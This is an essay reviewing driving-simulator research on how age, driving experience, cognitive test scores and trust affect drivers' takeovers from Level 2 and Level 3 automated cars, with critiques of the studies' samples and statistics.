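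Li and colleagues give more weight to the time budget. The four experiments that found no age gap allowed drivers between 4.5 and 7.5 seconds, while theirs allowed 20. Citing laboratory work on reaction times, they argue that older people respond more slowly but just as accurately in easy tasks, whereas in hard tasks they respond as quickly as younger people but make more mistakes. A long time budget makes a takeover easy, so older drivers differ mainly in being slower. Their weather results fit this well, because the age gap in takeover time shrank and errors increased as visibility fell.

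Two other results fit it badly. Clark's older drivers responded faster when they had more time, which should have narrowed any gap. Gong, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Age on Takeover Behavior in Automated Driving*, found that takeover time increased with age in Beijing even though drivers had only 5 or 10 seconds' warning. That study is not strong evidence. Only 13 of its 42 drivers were over 60, and those 13 averaged 64.7 years. In the journal's published review record, a referee asked why 60 should count as old, doubted that the sample was large enough, and objected that the analysis treated conditions separately although every driver had gone through all 16.

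The non-driving task probably explains more than the time budget does. Körber's phone questions left people free to look at the road, as did conversation, the favourite activity of Clark's older drivers. Molnar's participants had no task. In Newcastle, people had to keep reading from a screen off to one side, and the age gap in takeover time disappeared when the same people had been watching the road instead. An experiment that lets people stay half-attentive is therefore closer to the "watching" columns of the first table, where age had little effect.

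Miller's experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, because reading from a tablet produced no age gap there. Li and colleagues reply that Miller's participants could interrupt their reading whenever they liked. That may be right, but confirming it would require recordings of where the participants looked. The 2024 experiment doesn't fit well either, since its older drivers paid less attention to other tasks and were still slower. Age seems to slow something besides shifting attention back from a screen, perhaps making sense of an unexpected scene. Tests of attention and memory may measure that better than age does.

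### How far caution compensates

Older drivers in these experiments showed caution by choosing activities that left their eyes free, using the automation less, taking longer before changing lane, or braking early and keeping their distance. Many older people already avoid driving at night, in heavy traffic or in bad weather for similar reasons. *FAT Schriftenreihe 350*, a German motor-industry research report, warns that the strategies older drivers use to compensate could also impair their response to a takeover request.

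The Newcastle results show when that might happen. Taking three seconds longer to indicate matters little when the road is clear and the obstacle is 20 seconds away, but in thick fog the driver doesn't have that time to spare. Caution before the event is less likely to cause this problem, because a driver who is already watching the road has less catching up to do. But drivers can only be cautious in this way if they are free to choose where they look. The Newcastle drivers who had to read aloud weren't free to do so, so their results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of how they would behave in their own cars.

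Li and colleagues also report that Clark and Feng's older drivers were more likely than younger ones to become heavily engaged in non-driving tasks, while older drivers in the 2024 experiment looked at such tasks less than younger drivers did. Clark and Feng's drivers had been told the car would warn them, whereas those in the 2024 experiment had to supervise it. Older people may have taken each system's rules more seriously. If so, they would be safer than average at Level 2 and more at risk at Level 3. No experiment here compared the two levels directly, and checking this would take recordings from real cars.

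### Frail drivers and years of use

The participants were healthier and more active than the older drivers who most concern road-safety planners. Newcastle's older group consisted of active, licensed drivers, recruited partly through a user group for older motorists, and half of them drove more than 6,000 miles a year. Nobody was over 81, and Li and colleagues note that their sample included nobody over 85, when frailty is more common. People with early dementia, poor eyesight or stiff joints are unlikely to volunteer for these experiments. Older people are also more prone to simulator sickness, which was one reason for keeping the automated drives to a minute. These data can't establish whether the decline between the sixties and seventies steepens or levels off after 80.

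Comparing age groups at a single point in time also makes it hard to separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. People who are 75 today learned to drive in cars without any electronics, but future 75-year-olds will have used driver assistance for decades. Some of older drivers' slowness after reading from a tablet may come from unfamiliarity with the technology, and that part would shrink in later generations even if their reflexes were no better.

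Among the experiments that state a duration, the longest drive lasted well under an hour, and most participants were using the system for the first time. Years of ownership could help older drivers by teaching them what a takeover request sounds like and where to put their hands. It could also increase their learned trust and so reduce the caution that protected them. The favourable opinion among Newcastle's over-seventies is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, although liking a system after a few minutes in a simulator doesn't show that they would rely on it every day.

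## Takeovers and overreliance among novice drivers

Körber and colleagues thought that older drivers are cautious in a takeover because of their long driving experience. If so, new drivers should do worse. This is hard to test because "experience" can mean three things. *Manual experience* is how many years or kilometres someone has driven without assistance. *System experience* is how much they have used driver assistance. *Practice* is how many takeovers they have already made in the same experiment.

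Most studies of novices look at experience with manual driving, and their "experienced" drivers are often new to driver assistance. In *The Influence of Driving Experience on Distraction Engagement in Automated Vehicles*, He and Donmez (2019) required experienced drivers to have held a full licence for at least eight years, but most of the participants who drove with Level 2 assistance had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping.

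As with older drivers, experience with the system could make novices safer or more reliant on it. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* describes an on-road study of first-time Level 2 users, but it doesn't settle which is true. *Performance of an Additional Task During Level 2 Automated Driving* makes the right comparison, between 12 drivers without Level 2 experience and 9 with it, on a real motorway. But groups of that size can reliably reveal only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations.

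Researchers also define novice drivers differently. RMIT, a university in Melbourne, counts anyone who has driven less than 20,000 km in total. He and Donmez required drivers to have held a licence for under three years and driven less than 10,000 km in the past year. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues recruited people who had got their licence within the past year and driven less than 5,000 km. A driver who has held a licence for two years and driven 15,000 km, including 8,000 km in the past year, is a novice under the first two definitions but not the third.

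The experienced drivers in He and Donmez's experiment had all driven more than 20,000 km in the past year, so the experiment left out drivers with intermediate experience. Comparing novices with very experienced drivers is a good way to test whether experience matters, but it exaggerates how much of the variation among ordinary drivers experience explains.

### Speed and control in Level 3 takeovers

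In *Are novice drivers competent to take over control*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) compared 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers, all young or middle-aged, in a Level 3 simulator. The drivers had five or seven seconds to take over. The experiment also varied whether they were doing a visual search task on a screen when the takeover request came.

Novices took over about as fast as experienced drivers, and their minimum time to collision was no shorter. But their evasive manoeuvres were considerably less stable, mainly in speed control rather than steering.

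In Chen's experiment, the search task took drivers' eyes off the road and removed this difference, because it made experienced drivers much less stable and hardly affected novices. Manual experience may therefore help most at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to be watching, although Chen and colleagues tested only Level 3. It is also possible that the novices were already so unsteady that the task could not make them much worse. The Newcastle results showed the opposite pattern for age, with older drivers taking over more slowly than younger ones only after reading from a tablet.

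Dai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover*, also found that experienced drivers had better control, in this case of steering. They put 26 novices and 25 experienced drivers through two Level 3 conflicts in a moving-base simulator, with 10 or 30 vehicles per kilometre of road. Experienced drivers strayed less from the lane centre and swerved less sharply. The effect they report on takeover time came from traffic density. Surprisingly, drivers took over faster in the denser traffic, the opposite of what Körber and colleagues found.

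RMIT's *Driverless cars are no place to relax, new study shows* reports that novice drivers, those with less than 20,000 km of experience, responded more slowly and less effectively in conditionally automated driving, and that experience correlated highly with takeover performance. By contrast, Miller's experiment in *Exploring Transitional Automation with New and Old Drivers* (2016) found no significant differences between age groups that included young, new drivers.

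The evidence that novices control the car less smoothly is therefore stronger than the evidence that they respond later. However, Chen's null result on takeover time doesn't rule out slower responses, because an experiment with 24 people per group could easily miss a half-second difference.

### Awareness of hazards

A driver can brake promptly and hold the lane without having understood the scene. Latent hazards, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked lorry, test understanding better because the driver has to look at the right place before anything happens there.

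An earlier experiment by Samuel and colleagues found that younger drivers who were busy with another task needed at least eight seconds' warning to anticipate hazards as well as people who had been driving all along did. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with middle-aged drivers in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*. Some drove manually, while the others let the car drive and got an alert 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before the hazard. The middle-aged drivers anticipated more hazards overall than the younger ones had, and they needed less time to do as well as manual drivers.

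This fits with Chen's finding that novices were no slower, because the two experiments measured different things. A companion paper, *Are experienced drivers quicker to regain full situation awareness* (2016), notes that researchers usually judge a return to manual control by reaction time or stability. A novice could react quickly and still not know where the next danger might come from.

The title of Wright's paper credits experience, but the experiment compared middle-aged people with younger people from a separate, earlier experiment, so the groups differed in age as well as experience. Wright and colleagues also had a manual-driving comparison group of the same age, so the faster recovery isn't simply due to middle-aged people being better at spotting hazards in any car.

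### Whether novices overrely

The most direct evidence comes from He and Donmez's experiment, because its drivers chose when to look away. In the first phase, 32 people drove a simulator manually. In the second, another 32 drove it with Level 2 assistance. Half of each group were novices. Half of the novices and half of the experienced drivers had a touchscreen task they could start whenever they liked. They scrolled through ten phrases to find the one that matched a pattern, much like looking for a song.

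Novices and experienced drivers tapped the screen about equally often in manual driving, but novices tapped it more with assistance. Novices' glances at the screen were longer on average in both phases, and the gap was wider with assistance. All the drivers in the second phase had heard about the system's limits, and in a practice drive they had encountered a braking car that the system could not handle. So the novices looked away for longer despite knowing that the system could fail.

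That is decent evidence of poorer supervision, but it comes from eight novices and eight experienced drivers in each phase. The novices were on average 12.7 years younger, and the experienced drivers in the assisted phase were about six years older than those in the manual phase, so age could account for some of the widening gap. The researchers offered participants given the task a bonus of up to $8, based partly on their performance on it, which may have tempted students more than people with salaries. Wang and colleagues cite this one experiment for their claim that novices are more prone to risky distraction with automation.

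Novice and experienced drivers also differ in more than how long they watch the road. In *Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles* (2023), He, DeGuzman and Donmez recorded whether drivers looked at cues to upcoming traffic events and whether they prepared for those events, for instance by holding a finger over the button that switches the automation off. Experienced drivers prepared more often than novices but paid about as much attention to the cues, so they seem to have made better use of what they saw.

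Neither result shows overreliance in the full sense of leaving the system to do what it cannot do reliably. In He and Donmez's main drives, the assistance could handle every event, so nobody could leave it on when it was about to fail. The claim that novices would do so is an inference from their poor hazard perception. To know that the system is about to reach its limit, a driver has to recognise situations it handles badly. Novices recognise fewer dangerous situations, so they would presumably intervene less often or later. This is plausible, but a nervous novice might instead switch the system off at the first sign of trouble. A direct test would expose novices and experienced drivers to the same system failures without any alert and record when each driver intervened.

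Opinion surveys give little sign that teenagers trust the technology too much. *Perceptions of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and New Driver Safety*, by a researcher at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that many American teenagers and their parents doubted that assistance would make new drivers safer. State Farm's *Teens' Thoughts Regarding the Future of Vehicle Technology*, based on a 2018 survey, found general scepticism about fully autonomous cars. Wang and colleagues, however, describe novices as more inclined to adopt driving automation.

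People who are sceptical in a survey may not stay sceptical once they own the car, and these surveys cover a much wider range of technology than Level 2. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, advises parents to tell teenagers not to become reliant on assistance features. This advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that teenagers do become reliant.

### Youth or inexperience

Most novices are young, so a difference between novices and experienced drivers could come from youth or inexperience. If youth is the cause, perhaps because young people are readier to take risks, a 20-year-old who has driven 60,000 km should still supervise badly. If inexperience is the cause, someone who passes the driving test at 40 should do as badly as someone who passes at 20. None of the experiments above compares enough experienced young drivers or older novices to tell which explanation is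 right.

Evidence on distance driven suggests that inexperience matters more than youth. RMIT found that the distance people had driven since getting a licence mattered more than the number of years they had held it, although its press release puts this result under a heading about young drivers. *Highly automated driving*, an experiment with cognitive tests, found that annual mileage predicted success in a critical takeover, whereas age and years since licensing did not. Both results are correlations, and low mileage could be a sign of poor skill as well as a cause of it, because people who find driving stressful may avoid it.

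Future novices may also drive many kilometres without gaining much manual experience, because the car will have done part of the driving. Parents interviewed for *Learning to drive*, an IIHS study, worried that some features could interfere with good driving habits, though most said that assistance had made their teenagers safer. Half wanted to introduce it from the start, and half preferred to wait until their child had mastered the basics. They generally disliked lane-keeping assistance and preferred blind-spot monitoring, which leaves the driver in control. It is not yet known whether novices learn as much from 20,000 km with Level 2 assistance as from the same distance without it.

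### Training novices to take over

Wang and colleagues tested whether instruction could make up for some of the missing experience. They assigned 48 Chinese novices aged 18 to 30, none of whom had used driver assistance, to three programmes of 16 people each:

- **Baseline:** how to operate the system.
- **Knowledge and attitude:** also the system's limits, the effects of distraction, real crashes and the driver's legal responsibility.
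- **Knowledge, attitude and practice:** all of that, plus instruction in the steps of a takeover and four practice takeovers with feedback.

Each person then made four takeovers in a Level 3 simulator, with 6 or 10 seconds' notice of roadworks or thick fog. Before each takeover request, they were doing either mental arithmetic at their own pace or a memory task paced by the computer. The table compares the two fuller programmes with the baseline.

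| Outcome | Knowledge and attitude | With practice as well |
|---|---|---|
| Time from request to switching the automation off | 0.85 s shorter | 0.82 s shorter |
| Share of time looking at the road ahead before the request | 10.7 points higher | 13.1 points higher |
| Share of time looking at the task screen before the request | 14.6 points lower | 22.8 points lower |
| Average distance from the lane centre | No reliable difference | 0.11 m less |
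| Self-rated workload (0 to 20) | No reliable difference | 2.4 points lower |
| Trust in the automation | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

A gain of more than 0.8 seconds is large, since a car at 120 km/h travels about 27 metres in that time. But the practice takeovers added nothing to it, as people who had only heard about crashes, limits and liability were just as quick. Both trained groups had also been looking at the road more before the request, so part of the gain probably came from their having less to catch up on. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefits of the full programme to better skills, because trust did not change. That is a reasonable explanation for the steadier lane-keeping, but a greater willingness to watch the road explains the faster takeovers at least as well.

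The full programme's effect on scanning is harder to assess because the reported figures are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues report that drivers who had practised looked over a wider area during the self-paced task. They put the practice group 0.21 above the knowledge-and-attitude group and that group 0.19 above the baseline, which would put the practice group 0.40 above the baseline, but they report a difference of 0.10. Practice also increased the share of time spent looking at the mirrors, but by about half a percentage point at most.

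The trained drivers got less done because they were more vigilant. Those who had practised completed fewer arithmetic problems than either of the other groups, which is a drawback at Level 3, where the main attraction is being free to do something else. At Level 2, the same change in behaviour would be purely beneficial, so the attitude lessons seem more useful there than in the Level 3 cars they were designed for.

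Nobody knows whether the gain would last, because Wang and colleagues tested people immediately after the training. The participants had just heard about fatal crashes and legal consequences, and the experimenter knew which programme each had received. The effect on attitudes would probably weaken over months of uneventful driving as learned trust builds up. The takeover routine could also fade, because a driver whose system rarely fails has few occasions to use it.

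Attention training may help novices avoid long glances inside the car. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier field study of novices in ordinary cars, in which trained drivers looked inside the car for 2.5 seconds or more in 41.9% of scenarios, compared with 60.2% for drivers given placebo training.

Experienced drivers may need takeover training too. The University of Nottingham (2020) and the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity, used a Level 3 simulator to test behavioural training, including a checklist, with experienced drivers. Those who received the training behaved in a more measured way and better understood what the car could and couldn't do. Wang and colleagues expect experienced drivers to gain less than novices, but their experiment included no experienced drivers for comparison.

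## Cognitive tests as predictors of takeover success

Age and mileage only roughly predict what a driver can do. Some 70-year-olds keep track of several cars at once more easily than others their age, and laboratory tests measure such abilities directly. If a short test could identify the drivers who would struggle in a takeover, those drivers could get training or an earlier warning. Researchers have mostly tested this idea in Level 3 simulators, so their results reflect drivers' ability rather than their vigilance.

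### What people do in the tests

| Test | Ability | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Corsi block test | Spatial working memory | Watches squares light up one by one on a grid, then repeats the sequence. It gets longer until the person fails. |
| n-back | Updating of working memory | Watches a stream of letters or colours and presses a key when one matches the item *n* places back |
| Flanker | Inhibition of distractions | Gives the direction of the middle arrow in a row of five while the others may point the opposite way |
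| Stop-signal | Inhibition of an action already under way | Presses a key for the direction of each arrow, but must hold back if the arrow turns red |
| Task switching | Flexibility | Judges digits by one of two rules (odd or even, above or below five), which change every few digits |
| Multiple object tracking | Divided attention | Follows four of eight moving balls, then picks them out |
| Visuomanual coordination | Hand-eye control | Keeps a mouse cursor on a ball that bounces around the screen |

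Most scores are simple counts or times. For the Flanker and task-switching tests, however, researchers often measure how much longer a person takes when the arrows conflict or when the rule has just changed. A small difference indicates good inhibition or flexibility, respectively.

Stopping is harder to time because a person who stops presses no key. The computer varies the delay before the arrow turns red until the person stops about half the time. Someone who can still stop when the signal comes late must be quick at stopping. Researchers use this delay to calculate a stop-signal reaction time, and a shorter time means stronger inhibition.

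### A blocked lane and two faster cars

Schnebelen and colleagues' *Highly automated driving*, which linked annual mileage to takeover success, is also the most thorough trial of these tests. The researchers tested 118 people aged 20 to 60 for about an hour and a half each and put each person through one critical takeover in a Level 3 simulator.

The car followed another at 110 km/h while the driver read a scrolling text on a side screen for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the car in front moved left and revealed a stationary vehicle, and the takeover request came with a time budget of eight seconds, or about 244 metres. Two cars were approaching in the left lane at 120 km/h. The first entered the blind spot three seconds after the request, so the driver had five seconds from when the text stopped to see it in the mirror and judge its speed. The driver could move in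 between the two cars, slow down and change lane behind both, or brake to a stop.

Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 63 avoided a collision, most by stopping or slowing sharply. The other 50 hit something, usually the first fast car. Schnebelen and colleagues had excluded five more people because of technical problems or improper manoeuvres, such as losing control of the car or not responding to the takeover request at all. Those are surely failed takeovers, so it is odd to exclude them from a study of who fails.

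### What 70.79% accuracy is worth

Schnebelen and colleagues had 15 measures for each driver, including the test scores, age, mileage and years since getting a licence. They used a form of logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the measures into a probability of success. They tried every possible subset of the 15 measures (32,767 models) and kept the model that best balanced two kinds of error, predicting success for a driver who crashed and predicting a crash for a driver who succeeded. To score each model, they predicted each driver's result from a version fitted to the other 112 drivers.

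The selected model included five measures. The last column below shows each effect for a driver whose chance of success starts at the sample average of 56%.

| Measure | An improvement of one standard deviation | Change in the odds of success | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi | 2 levels higher | +56% | 66% |
| Visuomanual coordination | 8.9 points more time on the ball | +42% | 64% |
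| Annual mileage | 17,584 km more | +24% | 61% |
| Flanker | 2.8 points more answers correct | −30% | 47% |
| Stop-signal | 39 ms faster | −34% | 45% |

(The paper describes these percentages as changes in the probability of success, but a logistic regression gives changes in the odds, which are smaller once converted to probabilities.)

Using data from an hour and a half of testing and a question about mileage, the model correctly predicted takeover success or failure for 80 of the 113 drivers (70.8%). Predicting success for every driver would have been right for 63 (55.8%), which is 17 fewer.

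Even that gain is probably overstated. The model with all 15 measures predicted 68 drivers correctly, only five more than the constant guess. The rest of the gain, 12 drivers, came from searching thousands of models for a good one, and in a search that large some models will do well by luck. Predicting each driver from the other 112 doesn't solve this, because every driver's result still helped decide which model was chosen.

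Schnebelen and colleagues tested whether their result could be due to chance by shuffling the five chosen scores among the drivers 10,000 times, and no shuffled version performed as well as the original. But they did this only after choosing the model. A fair test would repeat the whole search on each shuffled dataset and measure how well the best model performed. The shuffled versions typically made about ten more errors than the original, so they were still right about 62% of the time with scores that carried no information about the drivers. On new drivers, the original model would probably be right between 56% and 71% of the time.

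When the measures were tested individually, only the Corsi score (p = 0.03) and the stop-signal time (p = 0.04) differed significantly between drivers who succeeded and drivers who collided. Neither difference would remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The working-memory result, at least, makes sense, because a driver who looks up from a screen has to remember a car seen in the mirror while checking the lane ahead. After the drive, participants marked on a diagram which vehicles they had seen and how fast each was going, and those who had avoided a collision did better. They may have had a fuller picture of the traffic, but a crash may also change how a driver remembers the scene.

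### Why would strong inhibition lead to collisions?

Surprisingly, stronger inhibition was associated with more collisions. The paper's concluding paragraph mistakenly states the opposite of what the abstract and figures show. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that people with strong inhibition shut out the moving traffic to concentrate on the text. When the takeover request came, they may have been slow to leave the screen, or may have treated the mirrors as another distraction.

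An earlier experiment with a similar scenario gives this a little support, because some drivers kept looking at the screen after their task had ended. But that doesn't show that those drivers had strong inhibition, and Schnebelen and colleagues did not track eye movements. The diagrams from their study could partly test this, since people with strong inhibition should have marked fewer of the fast cars, but the paper compares diagram scores only between drivers who succeeded and drivers who collided.

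The scores themselves are a bigger problem. The Flanker measure in the final model is the percentage of correct answers, and a high percentage might just mean that someone was careful. The extra time that people need when the arrows conflict measures inhibition more directly, but it didn't make it into the final model. One standard deviation in the percentage is also about two answers out of 80.

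The stop-signal score came from only 16 stop trials per person, a quarter of the 64 trials. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends at least 50 stop trials for comparing groups and warns that even 50 may be too few for comparing individuals. In its simulations, 25 rarely gave reliable estimates. *Failing to attend versus failing to stop*, which describes a version of the test with mouse movements, gives a lower figure of about 27.

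More trials might not be enough, because these tests were designed to show an effect that nearly everybody has. Conflicting arrows slow almost everyone down by similar amounts, so the differences between people are small compared with the measurement error. Hedge, Powell and Sumner described this problem in *The reliability paradox*, after retesting people on the Flanker, the stop-signal test and several others. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* adds that different tests of inhibition often correlate only weakly. The agreement between two such tests here is therefore not very reassuring.

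Measurement error pulls correlations towards zero, and with 113 drivers a correlation near zero can easily have the wrong sign. Until someone repeats the experiment with longer tests and an eye tracker, chance seems a more likely explanation than good concentration being dangerous.

### Different abilities with and without another task

In *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested 35 young drivers (mean age 28) and 35 older drivers (mean age 73) in Japan. They measured updating with an n-back test, flexibility with task switching, and inhibition with the Simon test, in which people press a left or right button according to a circle's colour while ignoring which side it appears on.

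Each person then took over in a desktop Level 3 simulator, both with and without a non-driving task. For the task, drivers pressed a button when they heard a particular letter, which left their eyes free. A lorry blocked the lane 100 metres ahead, giving drivers a time budget of four seconds.

Without the letter task, drivers who were more accurate at updating steered more steadily (an absolute correlation of 0.26). With the task, flexibility predicted steadier steering instead (0.29). This seems reasonable, since a driver who has been listening for letters has to switch to driving, whereas one who has been watching the traffic mainly has to keep track of how it changes. None of the abilities predicted how close drivers came to a collision. Inhibition didn't predict any of the measures, though Peng and colleagues think their Simon test was too easy to show differences between people.

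It is not clear that the task changed which ability mattered. The correlation for flexibility was 0.22 without the task and 0.29 with it. Only the second was statistically significant, but with 70 people the two are practically the same. Peng and colleagues also tested 20 correlations, from five ability scores, two measures of driving and two conditions. Two were significant, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance.

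The more serious problem is that Peng and colleagues calculated the correlations across both age groups together. The older drivers did worse on most of the tests and also steered less steadily, so almost anything that differs between 28-year-olds and 73-year-olds would correlate with steering. Judging from the group averages, age group alone would correlate with steering at about 0.3, as strongly as either test. To show that the tests add something to age, Peng and colleagues would have to find the same correlations within each group.

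### Working memory in Level 2 cars

Yan, Wang and He make this kind of comparison at Level 2 in *The Impact of Working Memory Capacity on Takeover Performance Among Older Drivers*, a draft paper for a 2026 conference. They gave 12 younger drivers and 12 older ones (aged 56 to 67) the operation span test, in which people solve sums while memorising a list. They then used a clustering program to divide the older drivers into groups with high and low working memory. The groups' average ages imply that eight drivers were in the high group and four in the low group.

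The simulated car gave no takeover requests, so drivers had to notice for themselves on four occasions that they needed to intervene. Meanwhile, they listened to a series of numbers and repeated each one after hearing the next.

| Measure | Younger | Older, high memory | Older, low memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the assistance on before taking over | 158 s | 143 s | 80 s |
| Minimum time to collision after taking over | 8.3 s | 16.9 s | 38.1 s |
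| Variation in lane position during the number task | 0.035 m | 0.046 m | 0.104 m |
| Variation in speed during the number task | 0.04 m/s | 0.27 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

In the first two rows, the low-memory group stepped in early and kept much larger safety margins, which is what drivers who doubt their own reactions need to do with a Level 2 system. These results suggest a different interpretation from the abstract's, which describes the group's performance as significantly poorer.

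Even the unsteadiness in the last two rows may be partly an artefact of when drivers took over. The number task began while the car was driving itself. A person can hardly hold a speed to within 0.04 m/s, so the assistance was probably still on most of the time for the younger drivers. The low-memory group took over sooner and would have done more of the driving by hand, which is less steady than automated driving. The significance tests add little support, because they have over 1,100 degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of evidence) when only 24 people are being compared.

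### Small samples and missing replications

In *The Effects of Working Memory Capacity on Situation Awareness During Takeover* (He and Li, 2025), 26 people rode for 25 minutes in a simulated automated car. Those with high working memory looked around more when they had to take over and knew more about the traffic.

Working memory was a useful predictor in four experiments, more than any other ability, but the findings agree less closely than that suggests. Schnebelen and colleagues found an effect for the Corsi test, but their final model did not include their n-back measures, which were the closest they had to Peng and colleagues' test of updating. The outcomes also differed, with one experiment measuring collisions, another steadiness of steering and a third awareness of traffic. None of these researchers checked an earlier result using the same test and outcome with new drivers.

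The samples are also too small for the effects that one should expect. As an illustration, suppose that an ability and a driver's average takeover quality truly correlate at 0.5, which would be impressive. Suppose too that half the variance in the test scores comes from lasting differences between people, and a fifth of the variance in a single takeover does. The correlation a researcher could expect to see is then

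0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.16.

An experiment needs about 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. The four experiments had 113, 70, 26 and 24 participants. Significant results from samples of this size tend to exaggerate the effect, because an estimate has to be larger than the true correlation to reach significance.

Repeating the takeover would reduce the noise but also change what the experiment measures. Schnebelen and colleagues chose a single takeover because people improve with practice and real emergencies are rare. Improving the tests is easier. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes a modified Flanker test that measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials, not many more than the 80 in Schnebelen's version.

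### What would happen if everyone took a test

Both Peng's and Yan's teams suggest cognitive screening for drivers of automated cars, possibly as part of licensing. Whether screening would work depends on how common failed takeovers are. In Schnebelen and colleagues' study, 44% of drivers crashed, but the team had chosen the scenario because it split drivers almost evenly in an earlier experiment. Presumably far fewer would fail in an ordinary takeover.

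Suppose that 5% of drivers would fail a takeover, and that a test correctly classifies 70% of those who would fail and 70% of those who wouldn't. The numbers below are illustrative and assume 1,000 drivers.

| | Would fail | Would succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 35 | 285 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 665 | 680 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 320 flagged drivers, about 11%, would fail a takeover. The test would also miss 15 of the 50 drivers who would fail. For even half of the flagged drivers to fail, the test would have to be correct 95% of the time.

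A figure of 70% is realistic for tests of this sort. *Clinical Tests Predicting On-Road Performance in Older Drivers with Cognitive Impairment* (Krasniuk, Crizzle and colleagues, 2022) compared test scores with ordinary road test results for 100 people. The best measure, a test of visual attention, correctly identified 79% of those who failed and 74% of those who passed. Schnebelen's model correctly identified 60% of the drivers who collided and 79% of those who did not. Even if the model were equally accurate in a new group of drivers, only about 13% of those it flagged would fail if the overall failure rate were 5%.

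A test can still be useful. Flagged drivers in the illustration are five times as likely to fail as the others (11% against 2%), which could justify offering them an hour of training or setting their cars to warn them earlier. It would not justify taking the system away from them, because 285 of them would have coped.

The alternative is to measure the driver's condition at the time. In the experiment for the AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023), 32 people played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car while sensors recorded their eyes, heart rate and skin conductance. Data from roughly the last 11 seconds before the event best predicted how they would take over, and skin conductance was the most useful signal. Such measurements could show when a capable driver is having a bad day, which a test taken months earlier cannot.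 The participants were 26 years old on average, though, so it is unclear whether the same signals would work for the older drivers whom the screening proposals target. The researchers also saw great potential in models that adapt to the individual driver, so stable differences between people may matter even when the car measures their momentary state.

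## Experiments on trust, personality and monitoring

Cognitive tests provide little information about whether a driver will watch the road. That probably depends more on trust and personality. To test this, some researchers have recorded where drivers look, when they brake and how readily they hand control to the car, rather than relying only on questionnaires.

### Trust and where drivers look

In one simulator experiment, 35 people did a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. Those who reported more trust glanced up less often, and increases in trust during the session were associated with fewer glances.

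Two more experiments found similar results. In one, drivers who trusted automated driving at the outset did more non-driving tasks and spent less time monitoring the road than distrustful drivers. In the other, more trusting drivers also had lower electrodermal activity (the skin's electrical response to arousal), so they seem to have been calmer and less watchful.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, also tested whether more trusting drivers responded worse. They gave 48 Chinese drivers a trust questionnaire and split them into two groups at the average score. Each driver then spent 30 minutes in a simulated automated car with a tablet in the middle of the steering wheel. The tablet showed variety shows to half the drivers and news to the other half. Every 20 to 100 seconds, a picture of a pedestrian appeared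 at the side of the road scene, and the driver had to brake within 2.1 seconds.

The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared. Both factors differed between drivers, so the two columns are comparable.

| Outcome | High-trust drivers | Effect of trust | Effect of programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking in time | Less often | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Braking time | Longer | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Time looking at the video | Longer | 0.12 | 0.19 |
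| Time looking ahead | No reliable difference | 0.06 | 0.15 |

(The paper prints 0.12 for both effects on time looking at the video, but its test statistic for the programme implies 0.19.)

The screen content therefore mattered about as much as the driver's trust in the car. Zhang and colleagues conclude that trusting drivers paid less attention to the road ahead, but over the whole drive that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.117). It came closest to significance in the first ten minutes, when the high-trust group looked ahead for about 253 seconds and the low-trust group for about 348 (p = 0.060). Looking ahead mattered for safety, since it explained about 20% of the variance in braking accuracy beyond what the driver's gender explained.

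The effect of trust on braking also faded. The high-trust group missed more pedestrians in the first ten minutes, but there was no clear difference in the last ten. This could be because prior attitudes matter less as people get used to the system. Half an hour of television may also have made everyone equally inattentive.

### Changing trust on purpose

All of these experiments measured trust rather than manipulating it, so they can't establish that trust affects how closely drivers monitor the road. A cautious person may distrust new machines and also watch the road closely, without either causing the other. When drivers fill in the trust questionnaire after the drive, their monitoring could also have affected their trust, because those who rarely looked up would have seen fewer of the errors that lower it.

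To test whether trust affects how drivers monitor the car, researchers have to manipulate trust. In one experiment, 40 people received an introduction to a Level 3 car that either promoted or lowered trust, then took a 17-minute motorway drive. The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. People who received the trust-promoting introduction looked less at the road and instruments, and more at their non-driving task, than the others did.

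In a critical situation halfway through, they took over 1.15 seconds later on average than the other group, and their minimum time to collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. Assuming 20 people per group, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

A delay of 1.15 seconds is large, close to the 1.4-second gap between older and younger drivers after reading in the Newcastle experiment, although the two scenarios differed. What people hear about a car before driving it may therefore matter nearly as much as several decades of age.

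This is good evidence that the introduction changed behaviour, but slightly weaker evidence that *trust* did, because an introduction that lowers trust presumably also teaches people something about where the system fails. There was also no group that got a neutral introduction, so it is impossible to tell whether the praise made behaviour worse or the warnings improved it.

In two harmless situations where taking over was optional, the odds of overruling the car were 3.65 to 5 times higher in the group with the favourable introduction, although more trust should have had the opposite effect. Perhaps those drivers were less patient with the car once it fell short of its description, but this is too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

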